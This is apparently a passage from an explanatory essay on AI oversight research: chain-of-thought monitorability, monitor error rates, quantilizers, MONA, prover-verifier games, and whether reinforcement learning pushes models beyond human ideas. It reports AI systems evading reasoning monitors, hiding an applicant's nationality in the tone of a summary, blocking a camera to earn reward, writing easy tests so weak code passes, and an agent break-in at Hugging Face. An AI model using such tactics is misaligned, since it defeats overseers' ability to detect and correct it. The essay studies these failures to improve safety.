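OpenAI returned to the question on 10 November 2026 in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, including both Korbak and Pachocki). The study measures monitorability indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

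The finding on reinforcement learning conflicts with the March result, but that result came from a small model trained on mathematics and may not apply to the largest systems. Korbak's explanation of the Astra drop also looks incomplete given the role of architecture, although OpenAI may still be right that its limited use of recurrence contributed little. Neither measure shows that a model will try to deceive anyone. According to Инк, a Russian business site, models with more control over their working were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests.

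The link with pretraining may be the hardest to avoid. Developers measure the quality of a pretrained model by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts the next token. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(token),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. This is the average surprisal, and lower is better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a LessWrong author writing as draganover collects evidence that lower perplexity reliably brings more ability to work without written reasoning. If so, a company could reject every form of latent architecture and still see its models write down less, because lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining.

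This weakens the argument from necessity over time. A model will still have to write out its reasoning for harder tasks. But the difficulty of any particular harmful act stays roughly the same while models become able to do more without writing, so they will need to write for fewer and fewer of these acts.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports Pachocki's fairly drastic response to this, a proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a definite safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, perhaps one that reads a model's internal states. The proposal treats readable reasoning as a temporary protection and does not ask every future system to think in English.

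### How much a partial record is worth

Sceptics argue that people will trust an incomplete record more than they should. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that monitoring a chain of thought could create a false sense of safety, because it can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens elsewhere.

How serious this is depends on what people infer from the record. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs, and a monitor reading its reasoning detects 60% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs. A flagged run then has about a 23% chance of being bad, and a cleared run has a 0.4% chance, down from 1% before monitoring. So a flag is a good reason to investigate, but a clean record is only modest reassurance. A developer who treated clean records as proof that a model was safe would be making the mistake the sceptics describe.

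A monitor that misses 40% of cases can still be very good at detecting a recurring problem. If a model cheats in five separate runs and the monitor has an independent 60% chance of catching it each time, the chance of missing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A developer might discover a bad tendency this way during training, when there are many runs and each does little damage. The monitor helps much less against a single irreversible act. It also fails to catch a recurring problem if its misses have a common cause, such as a kind of misbehaviour that never requires written reasoning.

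A British result shows that seeing a model's reasoning can even make a monitor worse at catching violations. In a security simulation by the AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that it missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, so the figures need caution. One possibility is that the monitor correctly suspected a violation but dropped the suspicion after reading a plausible justification. The institute also noted that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning.

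This result is evidence that more text doesn't always help, but it doesn't overturn the other findings. OpenAI's 2025 study found the opposite in almost every setting, and Exame mentions further tests in which reading the chain of thought revealed problems that the actions alone did not. A sensible response would be to run one monitor on the actions and another on the reasoning, and investigate if either raises an alarm. That would prevent a persuasive explanation from overriding a warning based on what the model did, but it would also produce more false alarms.

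Watching actions is also becoming more important in practice. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's documentation for its November models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. Monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Korbak and colleagues want companies to measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train or release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. They would also accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large improvement in a model's behaviour. That seems reasonable, but it relies on companies to judge their own trade-offs while competing with each other.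 They can demonstrate that a model is faster or cheaper much more easily than they can point to a harm that a monitor might have prevented.

Hashim reports that many people think OpenAI could have stopped the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face much sooner if it had monitored its agents' chains of thought better. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI later relied on those chains of thought to investigate the attack. Investigators can check even an incomplete record against the agents' actions.

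## Positions in between: limiting how far a machine departs from human practice

Monitoring works only if somebody notices a bad plan in time. Some researchers would rather decide in advance how far a machine may depart from what people do or can follow. Their proposals allow some search and limit the damage it can do, though they usually make the machine less capable.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative to programs that always pick the highest-scoring option. She called it a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It works in four steps:

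1. Take a source of actions, such as a model of how likely a person is to do each thing.
2. Rank the actions by their score on the stated goal.
3. Keep the best fraction q, measured by the source's probabilities, and discard the rest.
4. Choose at random among the actions kept, in proportion to their probability in the source.

With q = 1, the program imitates the source. As q approaches zero, the program comes closer to always choosing the best action the source would ever take.

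The safety comes from the random choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be fine, but a picker with a flawed idea of a good apple might go straight to the rotten one.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal version, and the limit on harm follows from it quickly. Write D(a) for the source's probability of action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. The actions kept in step 3 have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer has to multiply each one by 1/q to make them add up to 1. The discarded actions get zero. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

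Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

If a person would do an average of $10 of damage per decision, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would average at most $100. This bound covers even harms that the programmer never imagined. Taylor also proved that no other method guarantees a better result when the only thing known about the harm is how much the source does on average. *Explained simply quantilizers* regards this proof as the important part of the work.

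The same arithmetic limits how often a quantilizer takes good actions. Suppose a quantilizer samples from a model of human play in which move 37 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, Google's figure, and it ranks that move highest. With q = 0.01, it still plays the move only one time in 100.

| q | Most harm, compared with the source | Highest chance of playing move 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | 1 in 10,000 |
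| 0.1 | 10 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | Certain |

The rule that limits harm also limits discovery by the same factor, because it treats rare actions the same whether they are brilliant or terrible. AlphaGo's model of human play guided its search without limiting the probability of rare moves in this way. A quantilizer would probably have become more likely to play moves like the 37th only after professionals had adopted AlphaGo's style, changing the human play it samples from.

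Developers of language models already use a looser limit. Their training often includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, which *Explained simply quantilizers* compares to quantilization. The two can behave very differently, though. A 0.01-quantilizer has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and makes no action more than 100 times as likely. Raising one disastrous action from one in a million to one in ten, and leaving everything else in proportion, costs only about 1.1 nats. So a KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow an increase of 100,000 times in the one action that matters. (Best-of-n sampling is safer in this respect, since picking the best of 100 answers can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely.)

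### What a quantilizer needs from its source

The bound is only useful if the source is already fairly safe. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget to include a failure in the goal, but should remember to include the mistakes they often make. That is reasonable for a careful teacher, but it would not have been at Wells Fargo. If 5% of employees' actions had been opening fake accounts, and the goal had been to maximize the number of new accounts, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 might have opened only fake accounts.

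A source that isn't based on people can be worse. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes a proof that quantilizers still tend to seek power when their source gives every option equal probability. The biggest practical obstacle is probably finding a trusted distribution, a problem *Embedded Agency* raises.

Carey found that the bound also holds only if the effects left out of the goal can't be beneficial. Suppose 1% of a person's actions each do 100 units of harm, and the other 99% each bring an unscored benefit of 1 unit. The person loses 0.01 units on average, so a 0.01-quantilizer should lose at most 1. But if the harmful actions score highest on the stated goal, the quantilizer keeps only those and loses 100. Carey shows that if unscored effects can be good or bad without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

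Repeated decisions also weaken the limit, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a person might take each step of a five-step harmful plan one time in ten, and so complete the plan once in 100,000 attempts. If the harmful step always scores highest, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh at each step completes the plan every time. Choosing among whole plans instead would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, but a good plan made of equally unusual steps would be just as rare. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm.

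One objection is that a program satisfied with a good result could get it by building a maximiser and handing it the work. MIRI replies that people rarely do this. If people would hand over to a maximiser once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer drawing on their behaviour would do it at most once in 10,000.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the stated goal differed from the real one. In one, a program controlling a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and travel. Programs trained to maximise the stated goal exploited this difference in all three games and did poorly on the real goal; the robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these programs every time.

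The results were less impressive against plain imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat the imitator in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. The programs had learned from recorded games and only approximated a true quantilizer, so the experiment tested the idea in practice, not the theorem. The results still suggest that a designer might get most of the safety, and sometimes a better result, from plain imitation with no search at all.

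### Approving each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that it is hard to choose the right q or the right source. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, uses human judgement of actions instead of a record of human behaviour. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted.

An AI agent can cheat in a single step, for example by flattering a user, or over several steps. It might first disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have detected, and disabling the sensor may look harmless by itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward for the later step also makes the earlier one more likely, so the agent can learn the whole plan even if no person would have understood it.

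MONA cuts this connection:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what the agent achieves with it.
3. Training makes the action more or less likely according to that judgement and any immediate reward.
4. The task continues, but later rewards have no effect on how training treats earlier actions.

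In symbols, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest

immediate reward + expected sum of later rewards,

while a MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approved each step as leading somewhere good. Introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of the method's developers, Filan (2025) describes the standard as "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good".

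In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model marked the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and this mark counted a tenth as much as the mark for the code. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn full marks, but the agent's code passes all the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. An ordinary agent would earn 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with easy tests and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with thorough ones, so it learns to write easy tests. A MONA agent gets 0.1 for writing either kind, so it has no reason to prefer easy ones.

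This is roughly what happened. Ordinary training produced high measured scores, but separate, better tests showed that the code was poor. MONA produced better code despite its lower measured scores. The experiment was artificial in one respect, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

The second experiment is more relevant to readable reasoning. An agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality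 in the tone of the rewritten text, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's although the figures were identical.

When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality. So even plain English text can contain a message that its readers miss, and MONA removed the reward for including one.

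The third experiment used a simple grid. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Agents trained to look many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box, then pushed both boxes into the hole. A MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

### What approval rules out

Farquhar and colleagues admit that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve using MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. With MONA, an agent gets no reward for a plan whose merits the overseer can't see, whether the plan is harmful or brilliant.

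An agent trained with MONA can still do better than the people it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the result the expert would expect to get by taking over afterwards. In Go, the agent could consider every legal move at every turn and never get tired. The gain comes from choosing each step better, not from a strategy the expert wouldn't understand.

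How much MONA would lose depends heavily on the overseer. Fan Hui might have approved move 37, while the commentator who took it for a mistake would not have. Farquhar and colleagues also allow the agent to explain an action before the overseer judges it. This could save some good ideas from rejection, but it also gives the agent a chance to win approval with a misleading argument.

A developer might try to save more of them by letting the overseer see what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan experiment, where a separate, fixed model made the decision and the result served as approval. The agent learned to pass the nationality to that model through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned. They list six ways of producing approval, from an overseer who asks whether the action would fit her own plan to one who waits for the final result,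 which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Tying approval more closely to real results lets the agent discover more but also exploit more. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by Heath, begins to study this choice in the grid experiment.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The remedy is to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, but that may be difficult with a very capable agent, which could do a lot of damage in one step.

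Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks were still limited and developers could fix cheating as they found it. That advice looks less safe since the multi-step break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But the break-in happened during a test, not in training, so we can't conclude that MONA would have prevented it.

### Convincing a weaker checker

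Prover-verifier games restrict how a machine presents its answer, whereas quantilizers and MONA restrict what it does. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version developed at OpenAI for school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes a solution, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether it is correct.

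Training goes in rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains in two roles. The "helpful" role rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" role rewards incorrect solutions that do. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training for the next round, which gradually makes it harder to fool.

Ideally the result is both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, however cleverly a prover of the same kind has written it. Neural networks can only approximate these properties.

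Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to give correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. After training against the verifier, the helpful prover wrote solutions that were as easy for people to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. Surprisingly, solutions written for a small model also suited people.

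The helpful prover was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues called this gap a "legibility tax" and suspected that their method exaggerated it by using the same text as both the model's working and its proof.

Kim and Lee trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to turn its solution into something a verifier could check, while keeping the same answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right 22.3% of the time, which may be partly because it had no chance to work out the problem before writing its proof. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations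 easier to follow.

If this works at a larger scale, a machine could reason in any medium and still give people an argument they could check. Krenn's group benefited similarly from Theseus's readable answers. The translation may help people decide whether an answer is right, but it doesn't record how the solver found it, so it gives little warning of a model with a hidden purpose. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish checking a solution from explaining how the model reasoned.

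The method also needs training problems with known answers, and reasons that can be put into words. People can recognise a face without being able to say how, and Kirchner and colleagues expect such judgements to be hard to support with a written argument. Training also became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, though it went well with about a thousandth. Poor settings may have caused the instability, but if they didn't, people may be unable to check a system that is too far ahead of them, even if it is trained to explain itself clearly.

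### Permission by domain

Farquhar and colleagues point out that people could trust AlphaGo's move 37 to be good only because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. When the reward might be wrong, a strategy nobody understands could be a discovery or a way of exploiting the error, and people can't always tell which.

This suggests that a machine's freedom should depend on the task. It would search freely where the verifier is sound and mistakes do little harm, and would be restricted where neither is true. If the verifier is sound but a mistake could do serious harm, the machine can search freely as long as nobody acts on a result before checking it. If the verifier is unreliable but mistakes do little harm, people can treat the results as suggestions and fix the objective as they find gaps in it.

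The rule works only if the machine stays inside its domain. AlphaGo could only choose a point on a board. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a program that manages computing work in a data centre and can act freely within a safe range. They think limits like these suit games and structured tasks but not general-purpose agents, which have too many ways to reach any goal. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their view, because it began in a test where mistakes should have done very little harm.

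Theorem proving is the easiest case because a proof checker is a sound verifier and a rejected proof wastes only computing time. Keeping a system close to human practice would be a mistake here, since it would keep unusual ideas rare while preventing almost no harm. If a mathematician would try an idea once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer would try it at most once in 10,000. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

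In drug design, how far a machine should depart from human practice depends on the stage. A program can propose millions of strange molecules, and the bad ones do no harm while they exist only on a computer. But its predictions of how a molecule will behave in the body aren't a reliable check, and a search that relies on them too heavily will find molecules that score well only because the predictions are wrong. Laboratory tests catch some of these. Once people start taking the drug, mistakes can harm them, and even a clinical trial can miss a danger. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has a 37% chance of seeing no cases. So unrestricted search makes sense for finding candidates, but each move towards patients needs approval from people who have looked for specific dangers, though they don't necessarily have to understand how the program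 found the molecule.

A public policy decision fails both tests. If a government asks a machine to redesign unemployment benefits, the results take years to appear, and by then a bad design may have pushed families into debt. There is no agreed score either, because the government wants to reduce poverty, encourage work, treat people fairly and control costs. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley uses impossibility theorems from ethics to argue that no formal score for social outcomes can satisfy all the ethical intuitions people want it to respect.

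Step-by-step approval fits this case best of the methods described above. A prover-verifier game has no known answers to train on, and a quantilizer that imitated past governments would repeat their mistakes. Officials could ask the machine for unusual designs, adopt only those whose advantages they could explain to the public, and accept that they would lose some good ones. They could also try a design in one district first, which would limit the harm from mistakes and provide some real measurements. The government could therefore reasonably let the machine depart further from existing policy in a pilot than in a national reform.

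## Does training on human text keep a model within human ideas?

Both sides of the debate assume that a machine could move beyond human ideas if allowed to. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but language models start from an enormous amount of human writing. If that training confines them to ideas people have already had, allowing them to think differently would have no benefit. Safety researchers would also have less reason to fear strategies that nobody could foresee, although familiar kinds of cheating would still be a problem.

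### The argument from probability

Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that today's language models are confined in roughly this way:

1. A language model is a probability distribution over text, learned from what people have written.
2. An agent built on one chooses each action by predicting a likely continuation, so it follows the norms of a domain instead of breaking them.
3. Some agents can write new tools for themselves, which might in theory take them outside those norms, but the same language model writes the tools.
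4. So an agent can fill gaps in a conceptual space but can't transform it.

They make an exception for models that fine-tuning has pushed away from the human distribution.

Training on human text may make a new idea unlikely to appear in a model's output, but it doesn't normally make it impossible. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities normally gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text has one too. A model could therefore, in principle, write a proof that no mathematician has thought of. If the chance is too small for anyone ever to see this happen, the useful question is whether training or search can increase it.

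New ideas can also be expressed in predictable sentences. Einstein explained relativity in German, using mathematics his readers mostly knew. A long argument can reach an unfamiliar conclusion through steps that each look ordinary, so a model that always takes a likely next step may still arrive at a new idea.

The exception for fine-tuning is also large, because developers now train most leading models by reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. Researchers can test whether this training pushes a model beyond what it learned from people.

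### Counting what a model can solve

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has only two problems, and reinforcement learning makes a model much better at one but unable to solve the other:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
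|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model does eight times as well as the original on the first attempt, but the original is ahead from the 14th attempt onwards. In this example, training made the model more reliable but did not enable it to solve anything new.

Researchers don't know p in real experiments, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong.

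*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by the share of problems they solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The problems covered mathematics, programming and questions with images. The main mathematics tests used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

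A longer training run with one 7-billion-parameter model shows the two measures moving in opposite directions. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

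On the 2024 AIME competition, the original model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one the original missed.

Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the hardest problems that each model solved. The original model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems.

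The evidence that training doesn't greatly expand what a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that training reduces it. Some of the other training algorithms in the same study raised pass@256 slightly, but these gains were much smaller than the gains in pass@1.

### Why training tends to stay close to home

Yue and colleagues think that what a model learns in pretraining both helps and limits it. There are far more possible texts than Go positions, so a model starting from random text would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining on human writing enables the model to make sensible attempts, but nearly all the attempts it then learns from resemble that writing.

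Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show exactly where the learning stops. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training adjusts each answer's probability in proportion to

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the spread of rewards in the group.

If every answer is wrong, every reward is zero, so the top of this fraction is zero too. A small constant added to the spread prevents division by zero. The model then learns nothing about that problem from the reward. With eight answers per group, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, this happens more than 99% of the time.

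A stronger model can supply correct solutions that a weaker one doesn't find itself. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 let it solve far more problems than the original version, at every number of attempts they tested. Cai and colleagues used much less help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, the teacher wrote solutions to 20 problems near the edge of what the student could solve, and ordinary reinforcement learning followed. On average, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by 9.8 points over the original models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. This training gets a model past its own limits, but with methods the teacher already had.

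None of these tests directly measures whether a model has gone beyond human ideas. The benchmarks consist of problems people have already solved, and they score a strange new solution the same as a textbook one. A solution could also be within the original model's reach and still go beyond human ideas, because a model trained on text from every field may be able to combine ideas that no single author has combined.

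### When training adds something

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities if training runs long enough. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which the researchers periodically replaced with a newer version so that the model could change a lot, but gradually. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had.

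Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its models with thousands of attempts per question on most benchmarks. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. On one graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model answered 96% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the original, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

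Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. If a model answers a question correctly once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has only a 63% chance of getting it right at least once in a run of that length. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were nearly four times as many losses. ProRL's claim that training can add abilities therefore seems right for some puzzles, although the same training made other solutions harder to reach.

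Other experiments test whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. In a 2025 study, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model separate functions, f and g, but no combinations such as f(g(x)). They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them, and it could apply this skill in new settings. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a number puzzle and removed every problem based on the pattern A/B + C from the training set. The model learned to produce that pattern anyway.

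Later results are less encouraging. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend two-skill combinations to longer chains, but taught a model nothing about combining skills if its earlier training contained no combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising single skills helped little or not at all with chains of different skills, while practising whole chains clearly helped.

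*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a good explanation for the disagreement. What training can add depends on whether the model has the component skills and whether it sometimes combines them correctly by chance. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 41735 becomes 17354. G adds three to the first digit, so 41735 becomes 71735. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of the test problems that combined them.

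Two of the models still scored zero after reinforcement learning. The third, Gemma, rose to 48% on its first attempt. According to its training records, it had occasionally solved 6 of 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning, which provided enough correct solutions to reward. One of the other two models then received 100 worked examples of combinations. These raised its first-attempt score only to 6%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

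The amount of human guidance a model receives before reinforcement learning may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared two ways of training the same early version of a model. Reinforcement learning alone improved both pass@1 and pass@32. Training first on correct solutions to the same questions raised pass@32, but the reinforcement learning that followed slightly lowered it. The suggested explanation is that the model refines the solutions it has seen instead of looking for others. If so, human examples can make a model explore less during later training, though they don't set a fixed limit.

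These studies use small models, and outsiders generally can't repeat them on the largest systems because companies rarely release the versions from before reinforcement learning. A company might have a better way of making its models explore, but *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds no established method in published work.

### Search with a language model inside it

A model's habits matter less when another program runs it many thousands of times and builds on its best results. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with FunSearch, which they described in *Nature* in December 2023:

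1. People write a simple program for a problem, mark one function in it for improvement, and write a second program that scores the results.
2. FunSearch shows a language model two earlier versions of the function, in order of their scores.
3. The model writes a new version.
4. FunSearch runs it, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. Better versions are more likely to appear in later prompts. FunSearch also keeps several separate populations, and from time to time restarts the worst half from the best programs in the others.

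The best-known result concerns cap sets, which are familiar from the card game Set. Each card has four features, each with three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for each feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and the largest has 20 cards. Mathematicians study how large cap sets can be when the cards have more features. With eight features, the largest known cap set had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

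The argument from probability is much weaker when a search selects the model's best outputs and builds on them. Suppose a good program needs ten changes, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of making the right one each time. It would make all ten in a single attempt about once in 10²⁰ tries. If every change improves the score, a search that keeps each improvement needs only about 1,000 attempts. After a few rounds, the prompts also contain programs that no person wrote, so the model is no longer continuing human text. The advantage disappears if the changes help only in combination, because no single change then improves the score.

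AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on the same principle but uses stronger models and can edit whole programs. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice to multiply 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49.

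This is a real advance, with some qualifications. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 multiplications in 2022, though only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Abraham Waksman had published a method with 46 in 1970, but it assumes that a × b equals b × a, which isn't generally true when a and b are themselves matrices. His method therefore can't be used repeatedly on the blocks of a larger matrix, as Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's can. For n×n matrices, AlphaEvolve's method reduces the growth in multiplications from about n^2.807 to n^2.792. In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted it into a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

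People soon beat another of AlphaEvolve's records. On a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve had raised a lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Later the same month, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.17305 with his own construction. In a larger trial that November, Terence Tao and three colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several.

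These results refute the simple claim that a system built on human text can only return what people already know, because nobody had written down the 512-card collection or the 48-step method.

### Original ideas that resemble each other

Most uses of language models have no scoring program, so people have to judge the ideas. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote a research idea, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced others on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, gave the machine's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. Most of the researchers came up with their idea specifically for the study, so it may not have been their best.

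In 2025, Si, Hashimoto and Yang asked 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, which removed the machine's lead and on many measures reversed it. The machine's ideas had seemed original as proposals, but many turned out to be less effective or interesting when carried out.

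The system in the 2024 study also repeated itself often. Only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas it wrote on each topic were distinct. Different models repeat each other too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and studied the replies of more than 70 models. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most were variations on time as a river or a weaver.

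Schapiro and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. When 35 models invented concepts by combining unrelated things, one concept in five shared at least two invented properties with another model's answer to the same task. Two models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to overlap as two from different companies. Asking ten models for ideas therefore gives less variety than asking ten people who think independently.

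But nearly every model outscored the 75 human participants on the task itself, and the two groups drew on different areas of meaning. That difference is some evidence against the view that models only reproduce typical human ideas. It doesn't show much more than that, because 75 people can't represent the most inventive people in every field.

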